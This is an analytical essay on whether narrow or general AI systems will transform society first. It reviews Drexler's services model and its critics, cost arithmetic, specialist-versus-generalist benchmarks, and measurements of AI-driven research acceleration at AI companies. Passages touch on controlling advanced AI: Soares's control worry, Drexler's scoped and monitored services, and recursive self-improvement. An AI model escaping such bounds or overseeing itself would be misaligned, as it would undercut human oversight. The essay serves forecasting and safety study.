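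The lumpiness of tasks and the lumpiness of innovation can vary independently. Thousands of small improvements could produce a single general system that does nearly everything, in which case tasks would be lumpy and innovation would not. Conversely, a single breakthrough could produce a very powerful system for one branch of science. The history of inventions is mainly evidence about innovation, so it can't settle whether the first transformative system will be narrow.

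To estimate the lumpiness of tasks, Hanson looked at firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms running everything, and many people still find this plausible. Economists have studied why it hasn't happened, often as a question of "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract for an outside supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought that people who expect one unified AI were repeating this old mistake about firms, and also making a beginner's mistake about software by underestimating how hard it is to build large systems without much internal structure.

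The comparison with a firm is useful because it raises the question of whether one system that combines tasks would be cheaper or better than separate systems. But a firm that enters a new line of business usually has to hire and manage more people, whereas a developer that has trained a general model can offer it for a new task at little extra cost. What the model learned from one kind of text may also help with another. The dominance of language models among the largest training runs suggests that many intellectual tasks are better combined in one system. AlphaFold suggests that some scientific tasks are better handled by a specialised system, or at least were when it appeared.

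### What AI researchers expected in 2018

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 a version of this question and received 164 complete responses. They defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, which is close to the part of Karnofsky's definition that concerns jobs and wages. The questionnaire didn't mention their definition.

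The survey defined "human tasks" as all the distinct tasks that people were then paid to do. AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks, for instance, without replacing the lawyer. The paper contrasted narrow systems, in the usual sense, with a broadly capable system, a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks. Respondents estimated when AI systems could collectively do a given share of human tasks at least as well as a typical person (the narrow scenarios) and when one system could do so (the broad scenarios).

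The table gives the number of years after 2018 at which respondents put the chance at 50%. The combined forecast is the median of the probability curves fitted to each person's answers.

| Share of paid human tasks | Measure | AI systems collectively | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Median answer | 25 | 32.5 |
| 90% | Combined forecast | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| 99% | Median answer | 50 | 50 |
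| 99% | Combined forecast | 50.4 | 56.5 |

The wording of the questions is much of the reason these experts seem to have expected narrow systems to get there first, at least at the 90% level. If one system can do 90% of human tasks, then AI systems collectively can do them too, so a consistent respondent can't give the collective achievement a later date. The gap of seven or eight years shows that the typical respondent thought a collection might manage it sooner, but not that they expected every system in the collection to be narrow. The order is also reversed in the mean answers at 90%, which were 65 years for the collection and 61 for the single system, although a few very distant dates can dominate a mean.

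Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked respondents when AI could do 50% of human tasks, and the median answer was 10 years. They asked this only about the collective case, because they did not envision a broadly capable system that could do only half of human tasks. This assumption excluded a general system with very uneven abilities, which is roughly what today's language models are.

The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year date passed in 2023, but the estimate is hard to score because doing so would require a list of all paid tasks, a way to weight them, and a test of AI against a typical person on each.

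The best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeds on about one project in six, well below the 40% of tasks that respondents expected AI to manage by 2023. This rough comparison suggests they may have been too optimistic, but the index is a harder test because it judges whole projects against the work of paid specialists. It also leaves out physical work, where AI might do worse. The 60% estimate is for 2028 and can't be checked yet.

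These numbers called for caution from the start. Answers about the share of tasks covered the entire possible range, and the paper described them as having minimal value for quantitative forecasting. The survey also included four questions about the near future, such as whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021. Of the 157 respondents classified as experts in the paper, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one of these questions. Forecasters who claim certainty about such events may not be good at judging dates decades away.

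### Specialisation as a goal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, restate the case for specialised systems in an era of general models. They question the use of human intelligence as the standard for generality in most definitions of AGI.

Proponents of this argument say that humans are specialists too. Evolution shaped people for tasks that mattered to survival, such as walking and recognising objects, which feel easy to people but are hard for machines. Chess feels hard, but it is not especially hard to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. Proponents add that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive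 the tasks they can't do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true but matters little to the dispute about transformative AI, because most possible problems are of no interest to anyone. A system that could handle the same small fraction as people would transform society, whether or not it deserved to be called general.

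The argument that specialised systems will outperform general ones is more relevant. It starts from limited resources and the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. Training one model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. A system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will therefore probably predict structures less well than a system built only for that. The main example is AlphaFold.

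The paper acknowledges two important exceptions to the argument. Training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, as programming and mathematics plausibly do. A large model can also contain specialised parts and send each query to the right ones, as some language models already do, while remaining one general system to its users. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect a specialised system to perform best on an unusual task, but much less reason to expect one to be the first to perform a transformative task, since the first system to do something need not be the best possible one.

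Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. This is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't. It doesn't need to be good at all of these tasks at once. The idea resembles Drexler's separation of learning from doing, in which a broad ability to learn produces narrow skills as people need them. By the usual standard, though, a system that could adapt to any human task would be very general.

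The paper proposes measuring progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because a checklist of tasks would never be complete. This measure is attractive for forecasting, since a system that learns quickly could become transformative soon after someone gives it the right task. But testers would still have to choose which tasks to time, how much data and computation to allow, and what level of performance counts as having learned the skill. The paper limits the relevant tasks to those with "utility" and leaves the definition of utility to other work.

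## The argument that a general system will come first

Drexler expected a collection of specialised services to appear before any single system that could do everything. Replies to his report give three arguments that a general system will come first. It may be cheaper than many narrow ones, it may perform better, and some transformative tasks may be impossible without it.

### Cost

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post about "comprehensive AI services", objects that training a separate model from scratch for every task would be extremely wasteful. That approach might have made sense in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny, but not when training a model to perform adequately takes something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can instead train one foundation model and fine-tune it for each task by training it a little further on examples of that task. Most of the money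 then pays for knowledge that many tasks can share.

The post illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task in the economy, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Companies would start with the most profitable tasks and reach the others slowly, as economic growth made them affordable. Suppose instead that a general system costs $999 billion to create and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but each one after that costs only $1 billion. Society would go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

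The example generalises easily. Let c be the cost of a narrow system for one task, G the cost of the general system, and a the cost of adapting it to one task. Automating n tasks costs cn by the narrow route and G + an by the general route. If c is greater than a, the general route is cheaper when

n > G/(c − a).

With G at $999 billion and a at $1 billion, the number of tasks needed depends heavily on c:

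| Cost of each narrow system (c) | G/(c − a) | Tasks at which the general route becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 | 2 |
| $50 billion | 20.4 | 21 |
| $10 billion | 111 | 112 |
| $2 billion | 999 | 1,000 |

The post's figures favour the general system as strongly as possible without making it cheaper than a narrow system for a single task. Even if each narrow system cost $50 billion, a general system would still be much cheaper than building a narrow one for every task in an economy with thousands of tasks.

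But one task may be enough to transform society. Suppose that a narrow system costing $50 billion could perform that task, while a general system would cost $1 trillion. The general system would become cheaper than separate narrow systems only at the 21st task, which would not matter to a developer who needed just one. Someone can therefore accept the whole cost argument and still expect a narrow system to come first, provided that a cheap transformative task exists.

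This reply works only if developers can recognise the task in advance. If they had to automate 21 candidates to find the one that transforms society, the general route would be cheaper. The reply also counts the full cost of the general system towards the transformative task, although companies build general models to sell for ordinary work such as writing and programming. Once a company has paid for such a model, adapting it would cost $1 billion, while building a new narrow system would cost $50 billion.

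General models can earn money before they are fully general, because generality comes in degrees. The post notes that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. Its author guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. Income along the way makes a large G easier to finance and the change less sudden than the trillion-dollar example suggests.

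Drexler has since made a cost argument in the other direction, in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). The computation needed to train a language model grows with its parameter count times the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameter count, so training cost grows roughly with the square of model size. The computation that trains one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. In the terms used above, c would be a hundredth of G for the mid-sized models. Even if adapting the general model to each task cost nothing, it would be cheaper than training separate mid-sized models only if there were more than 100 tasks. Drexler adds that the smaller models would do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar once in use.

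The arithmetic counts only computation, and it favours specialisation only where a small model can do the job. Drexler acknowledges that someone also has to decide where specialisation makes sense, collect the data and judge the results, and people with that expertise mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not at AI companies. This made ever larger general models "the path of least resistance". He expects the obstacle to shrink as AI assistants help cardiologists build cardiology models and materials scientists build materials models. But those assistants would have to be fairly general, so a wave of cheap specialised models built with their help would come after general systems.

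Running costs are a better reason to expect specialised systems to survive. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that companies will fine-tune a general model and then compress it as far as the task allows. A translation model could be small, but an AI chief executive might need to be more general than any person, and compressing it would save money but make it worse at the job.

### Performance

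Rohin Shah gave a different reason in 2019, in his summary of Drexler's report. He thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training works better than a structured approach wherever it is possible. End-to-end training teaches one model to go straight from the raw input to the final output, whereas a structured approach divides the work into stages that people design. Shah thought end-to-end training had already proved better in computer vision and language processing and was starting to do so in robotics. He therefore expected a unified agent to do better than services at most tasks.

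Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), added that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. His example was writing the post itself. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through conversations and reading, which drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the post. Ngo accepted that an advanced system might have separate parts, but he objected to having people specify what each part does and how the parts communicate. He thought people don't understand how best to organise thought well enough to compete with a system that learns how.

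Ngo also argued that services would tend to merge. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, building those once and sharing them would be more efficient. A combined system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient still, since developers wouldn't have to retrain it for each one. He thought such a system would be the kind of general intelligence that Drexler had hoped to avoid.

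Shah and Ngo later discussed the post and agreed that much depends on whether tasks can be broken up. If tasks can be broken up, a group of services might match a unified system. Otherwise, someone has to build a system that handles the whole task.

Both replies concern which kind of system will eventually prevail, but both men partly agreed with Drexler about which will come first. Shah expected comprehensive services before a unified agent, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. Ngo was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. If this happened across most professions, he thought, society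 could change massively.

Neither of these concessions implies that separate narrow systems will transform society before a general system of uneven ability does. Ngo was comparing services with a single system that could do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. A system can be general long before it meets that standard, and language models already are. The services that replaced lawyers and accountants might also all run on the same general system.

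A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a condition under which training on many tasks needn't hurt performance on any of them. It concerns the excess loss of a model trained on an equal mixture of tasks, meaning how much worse the model predicts the next piece of text than the best possible predictor would. If the excess loss on the mixture is zero, it is also zero on every task in the mixture, so no model specialized for one of those tasks can outperform the general model on it. Roughly, such a model has kept every distinction that any of the tasks requires. A specialist can ignore distinctions that its own task never uses, but it will then do worse on tasks that use them.

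The theorem guarantees only that a generalist that has learned the whole mixture perfectly will match each specialist on that specialist's own task. Goldfeder and colleagues stress that real models have limited capacity and that tasks can compete for it. So the theorem shows that generality doesn't have to reduce performance, but not how much it does in practice or which kind of system will be ready first.

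There is some evidence that language models perform worse when used as general agents. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models both as general agents and in set-ups specific to one domain. Most did substantially worse as general agents, with average relative drops of 10% to 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% of its score in the reasoning domain. These results suggest that a general model might first perform a transformative task inside a set-up tailored to that task. They aren't evidence for building narrow models, because the models were the same in both conditions.

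### Necessity

The boldest of the three arguments is that no collection of narrow systems could do a transformative task. Nate Soares, who works on keeping advanced AI under control, made a version of this argument in a 2022 imagined exchange with Drexler, acknowledging that he might be misrepresenting Drexler's views. Soares expected that if AI were divided into services, as Drexler proposed, either the services would fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem of controlling it.

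Soares was judging a safety plan, so by "irrelevant" he meant too weak to protect the world from dangerous AI. His claim also applies to transforming society if that is similarly demanding. He offered it as a summary of his view, without a full argument. He separately claimed that undivided systems would rapidly gain abilities and end the world before people using divided services could save it. Even if that is true, the services might have been able to transform society with more time.

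The best answer to Soares is that a service can be very capable without having broad discretion. Drexler develops this idea in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he models the use of advanced AI on how institutions carry out large projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans, with advice from other systems about problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan in pieces, each with a fixed scope and budget, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Every system involved could be superhuman, but each is limited to its assignment, which ends when the work is done.

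If this works, Soares is wrong to assume that general intelligence inside a service brings the whole control problem with it. But much of the argument that a general system will come first still holds. A system that can plan an ambitious project, or find the flaws in someone else's plan, needs broad knowledge and judgement, so at least one of the services is a general system. Drexler's comparison has the same problem. He points out that people reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything about a spacecraft, but everyone working on a spacecraft has general intelligence.

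A supporter of the narrow-first view has to argue instead that services without general intelligence can still matter a great deal. No one would say that AlphaFold has the heart of intelligence, but it is useful because biologists decide which proteins to study and what to do with the answers. People could supply the general ability in the same way for a narrow system that transformed another field. Soares gives no reason to rule this out, though the pace of change would then depend on how quickly people can do their part.

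### The rise of general language models

Most of this was speculation when Shah and Ngo replied to Drexler in January 2019. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model shortly afterwards, and general language models later took over work that had required separate systems.

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 in light of these developments. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models were a single general technology that could translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions, write code and search the internet. He conceded that they significantly weakened one of his main arguments, that a unified system would be harder to build because of its complexity, though he didn't think they refuted it. He now thought that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had expected, and that people would likely develop them.

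He thought specialisation still mattered. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts that set the context, which makes the models better, cheaper and more reliable. His new principle was that "generality facilitates specialization". On this view, the general model comes first and specialised services are developed from it, which reverses the order in his original report but keeps much of what it said about how people would use AI.

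One reader of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought the field had moved towards a single unified system. The reader said that Drexler had described a modular world of services, but there were instead three big laboratories with three big models, each running as identical copies with the same memories. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, which did not try to coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals. Human assistants are also highly general, yet human labour is divided into many jobs.

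They disagree mostly about whether AI will act as one agent, and the general-first view doesn't require that it will. Both sides agreed that GPT-4 was highly general. That doesn't show that a general model will be the first to perform a transformative task, because a general model can take over existing work without having been the first to do it. Machine translation, for example, existed well before general language models could translate.

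Drexler's later work describes systems that combine general and narrow components. His example in *Orchestrating Intelligence* is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He calls generality a specialty of its own in such systems. If something like Biomni transformed medicine, both sides could cite it as support, since the results would depend on both the narrow tools and the general model that decides when to use them.

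### Comparisons on the same task

Computer vision is a useful test because researchers built specialised models for it long before general models could process images. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) compared general models with specialists on standard tasks, including object detection (finding the objects in a picture) and segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to each thing). GPT-4o and similar models did respectably on a broad range of tasks but fell short of the best specialists.

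About a year later, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among other models, found that general models had become competitive with specialists at detection and segmentation. It reported the same trend in judging image quality. Specialists still did better on tasks that require expert knowledge, precise geometry, consistency between video frames or faithful reconstruction of detail. The two papers are separate evaluations, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but general models clearly improved relative to specialists. Even so, specialists reached that level before general models did, and a narrow-first forecaster could reasonably expect the same sequence for a transformative task.

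In science and medicine, the specialised models in recent tests are usually language models with extra training in the field, and they haven't done well. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions that combine scientific knowledge with visual evidence from experiments. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best specialised model scored 29.0% and beat several mid-ranking general models. The paper warns that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training, so the general models may have scored higher because developers spent more on them.

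*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) largely avoids that problem by comparing models from one family, each with about 8 billion parameters. UltraMedical, a version with extra medical training, did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The extra training had apparently put too much weight on parts of the model that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge. Training a model for a subject can therefore make it worse at that subject, though this evidence comes from one family of small models in one field. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently outperform general ones in everyday clinical practice.

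*Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compared Jev, a specialised model, with up to six leading language models on 13 benchmarks. Jev came first on two, including a test of school-level science questions, and last on four. On one set of mathematics problems, it scored 17.7 points below the median of the general models. Most of the benchmarks cover broad knowledge and reasoning, so the results are better evidence of the performance a specialised model loses outside its specialty than of how well it does its own job.

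Specialized models still clearly outperform general ones on some well-defined tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a sentence are connected, such as one causing the other. Language models with fewer than a billion parameters, tuned on examples of the task, scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard test. Leading general models scored 0.70 and cost far more to run, but they had to work without any examples, which explains part of the gap. The specialists were also made by tuning existing language models, which fits Drexler's revised principle.

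A small specialised model suits relation extraction because the set of possible answers is fixed and, as with protein structures, researchers have plenty of known answers to train it on. A specialised system could well be the first to perform a transformative task with these features. If the task instead requires defining the problem or combining several kinds of evidence, the comparisons from science and medicine suggest that a general model is more likely to be first.

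## The argument over whether AI research will be transformed first

Many forecasters expect AI research, the work of designing, building, training and testing new AI systems, to be the first task that AI transforms. Some of this work has clear answers, such as whether code runs or whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but deciding which methods are worth trying takes judgement. If the forecasters are right, whether the first transformative capability is narrow will depend on how much of the work AI has to do.

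### Reasons to expect it first

AI companies understand AI research better than any other kind of work. They can tell whether a system has done it well, and they have years of code and experimental results to train it on. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, unlike nursing or laboratory biology, and few regulations require a human to do any particular part. AI researchers' salaries are also very high, so a system that is expensive to run could be worth using there before it was elsewhere.

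Research can also tolerate more mistakes than surgery can. A research team can try ten ideas and discard nine if the tenth works, but a surgeon has to get almost every operation right. AI that is occasionally brilliant but often wrong would therefore be useful in research sooner than in surgery.

The main reason, though, is that speeding up AI research brings forward every later AI system, including the ones that do accounting, while speeding up accounting does little to help build the next AI system. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among several companies focusing on this. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How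 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such plans make the forecast partly self-fulfilling, because AI companies choose what to automate first.

Forethought suggests judging which transformation will come first by factors including its technical requirements, the investment in it and the time it would take to spread. AI research attracts a great deal of investment, and new models can be adopted very quickly because a developer can use them as soon as training ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic promised in November 2026 to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. In most other industries, two weeks would not count as a delay. The technical requirements are harder to judge.

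### The parts of AI research

An AI research project involves choosing a question, designing experiments, writing the software, running the experiments and interpreting the results. Current AI systems are strongest at writing software and running experiments.

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software. People still check that code, so the figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review is now the main constraint on the company's work.

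CORE-Bench tests a system's ability to run experiments by having it reproduce a published paper's findings from the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This is a useful skill for a researcher, but the original scientists had already chosen the question, designed the study and shown that it worked.

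The evidence on designing experiments is thinner. Anthropic compared the next steps models proposed during research sessions with the ones human researchers had chosen. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If the comparison was fair, the best models went from about even with the researchers to clearly ahead in five months. But someone had already decided what each session was about, so the comparison didn't test whether models can choose worthwhile projects.

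People are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. An outside assessment in late 2026 reached a similar view. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

AI research is narrow in subject but requires a broad range of abilities. As Drexler argued, separate specialised systems could in principle do each part of it. In practice, Anthropic uses Claude, a general system, for many of the parts. If systems like Claude take over all of AI research before any other field, the first transformative system will be general, as the general-first view predicts, though supporters of the narrow-first view could still say that the task was narrow.

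### Pretraining as a narrower target

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the usual focus on fully automating AI research misses something crucial. He thinks AI could bring about a sudden change by contributing to just one part of that research, the work on pretraining algorithms. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, before developers train it further for particular uses.

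Pachocki measures progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text on average, with lower values being better. On OpenAI's main internal dataset, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT‑3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT‑4. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

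Finding better ways to pretrain models is the best candidate within AI research for a narrow transformative task. AI could do this work while people continued to choose products, run the company and design safety tests. Each discovery would improve a system that people can use for almost anything. The system making the discoveries could still be general, as OpenAI's own models are.

Pachocki acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with mathematics: deep learning relies more on experiments, so researchers still have to wait for a computer to test a good idea. OpenAI's own record also gives limited support to the argument. Its perplexity scores improved much faster in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

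Pretraining may also matter less than his argument needs. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT‑4 and GPT‑5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from other work, such as training models to reason. Zvi also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

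### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

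Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate records of its work, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model that overrates AI's contribution would inflate the index, and Anthropic would have trouble noticing.

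Even a perfectly accurate index would not show how hard the remaining work is to automate. If the 26% consists mainly of routine tasks, the rest would be harder to automate than the rapid rise suggests. One forecaster extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027, but this assumes that choosing problems will be automated about as quickly as writing code was.

Ghaffary notes that OpenAI also reported on its efforts to automate research that month. OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Like Anthropic's index, OpenAI's report implies that current systems still fall short at choosing which questions to research.

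In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks may not reflect how much automation is happening. One measure they propose is the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If AI were replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries towards computers. Accountants could track this without using a model's ratings, though the share would also rise if companies bought more computers for the same researchers.

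### How much faster AI research has become

Automating AI research matters to the forecast only if it speeds up progress. The best evidence on whether it does comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though they give it access to their models.

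METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

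Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. The higher figures could be compatible with the lower ones. If staff did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the whole would take about half as long.

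The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, on which AI may be improving faster than on ordinary work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

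Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The result also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

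If METR is roughly right, AI research sped up considerably while people still directed it. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assistance rather than AI working alone. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, METR had already objected that the company overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A forecaster who waits for an AI system that can do everything a researcher does could therefore miss the start of the change.

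Doubling one company's rate of progress falls far short of transforming society, and the gains might not continue. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but wasn't confident that none existed. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own safety threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build, not those it has. At the end of that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

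### The case for broad automation

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives the main argument against expecting research to be transformed first. The argument covers research and development (R&D) of all kinds. It starts with the sources of growth in output per hour of work, using US figures, mostly for 1988 to 2022.

| Source | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
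|---|---|---|
| More capital per worker | About 0.95 | About 50% |
| Private R&D | 0.2 | About 10% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | About 10% |
| Everything else, such as better management and learning by doing | About 0.55 | About 30% |
| Total | 1.9 | 100% |

Since R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth, Epoch AI expects most of AI's economic value to come from doing ordinary work. It estimates that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same percentage increase in R&D. It accepts that automating all R&D and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points a year to growth, but claims that people would have more valuable uses for AI capable of that.

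Even if that is right about value, AI could still transform research first and create most of its economic value later, in other work. The same figures can support putting AI into research first while AI labour is scarce. Epoch AI says that the US spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on R&D labour. Doubling R&D labour would therefore take about a twentieth as much AI as doubling all other labour, for about a fifth of the benefit. Each unit of AI would do roughly four times as much good in research, or somewhat less after allowing for the equipment that research also needs. But most of the benefit would go to people outside the company doing the research, so companies might still prefer to automate ordinary jobs.

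Governments may not be trying to maximise output. Automating research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons could increase a country's power more than automating shops and offices would, even if it added less to the economy. Growth figures also understate the value of some research. For example, a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on productivity.

Epoch AI also argues that research requires too many abilities to be transformed first. It examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one qualified. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI argues that by the time AI could do all of this, it could also do most other jobs.

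This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, which doesn't involve handling tissue samples. AI researchers do need to plan long projects, operate software and work with other people, as many office workers do. But recent evidence doesn't show AI doing a much larger share of ordinary remote work than of AI research. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched professionals on about one freelance project in six, while Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the index requires finished work of professional quality and Anthropic's measure allows for supervision.

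### Whether better ideas need more computers

Even if AI research is transformed first, Epoch AI doubts that automating it would speed up progress dramatically. Suppose AI systems that do research improve their own software, so the same computers can run more of them, and these improve the software further. Epoch AI thinks this loop would be about as likely as not to become explosive if progress depended only on research effort. But research also requires experiments, which need computers. Once the available computers were in full use, running more experiments would require making more chips.

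How soon this would matter depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the input in short supply eventually limits the result. As an illustration, suppose that thinking and experiments start out equally important and that the capacity for experiments stays fixed. In the standard constant-elasticity model, unlimited thinking could then speed up research by a factor of at most

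2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The limit is 2 when σ is 0.5, about 5 when it is 0.7 and 512 when it is 0.9. At 1 or above, there is no limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, but it knows of no good estimate for AI research, where a small difference in σ can make the difference between a modest acceleration and an enormous one.

Epoch AI adds that programmers had already automated much of their work without any dramatic acceleration in science. METR's later assessment found a substantial acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. This weakens Epoch AI's historical argument but not its argument about experiments, because a doubling is possible under any of the values above. Another doubling or two at Anthropic, without a matching increase in computers for experiments, would be much stronger evidence against Epoch AI's view.

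AI could speed up its own development by helping design better chips, as well as by improving software. Better chips would relieve the shortage of computation, although factories would still have to make them.

### Change before general intelligence

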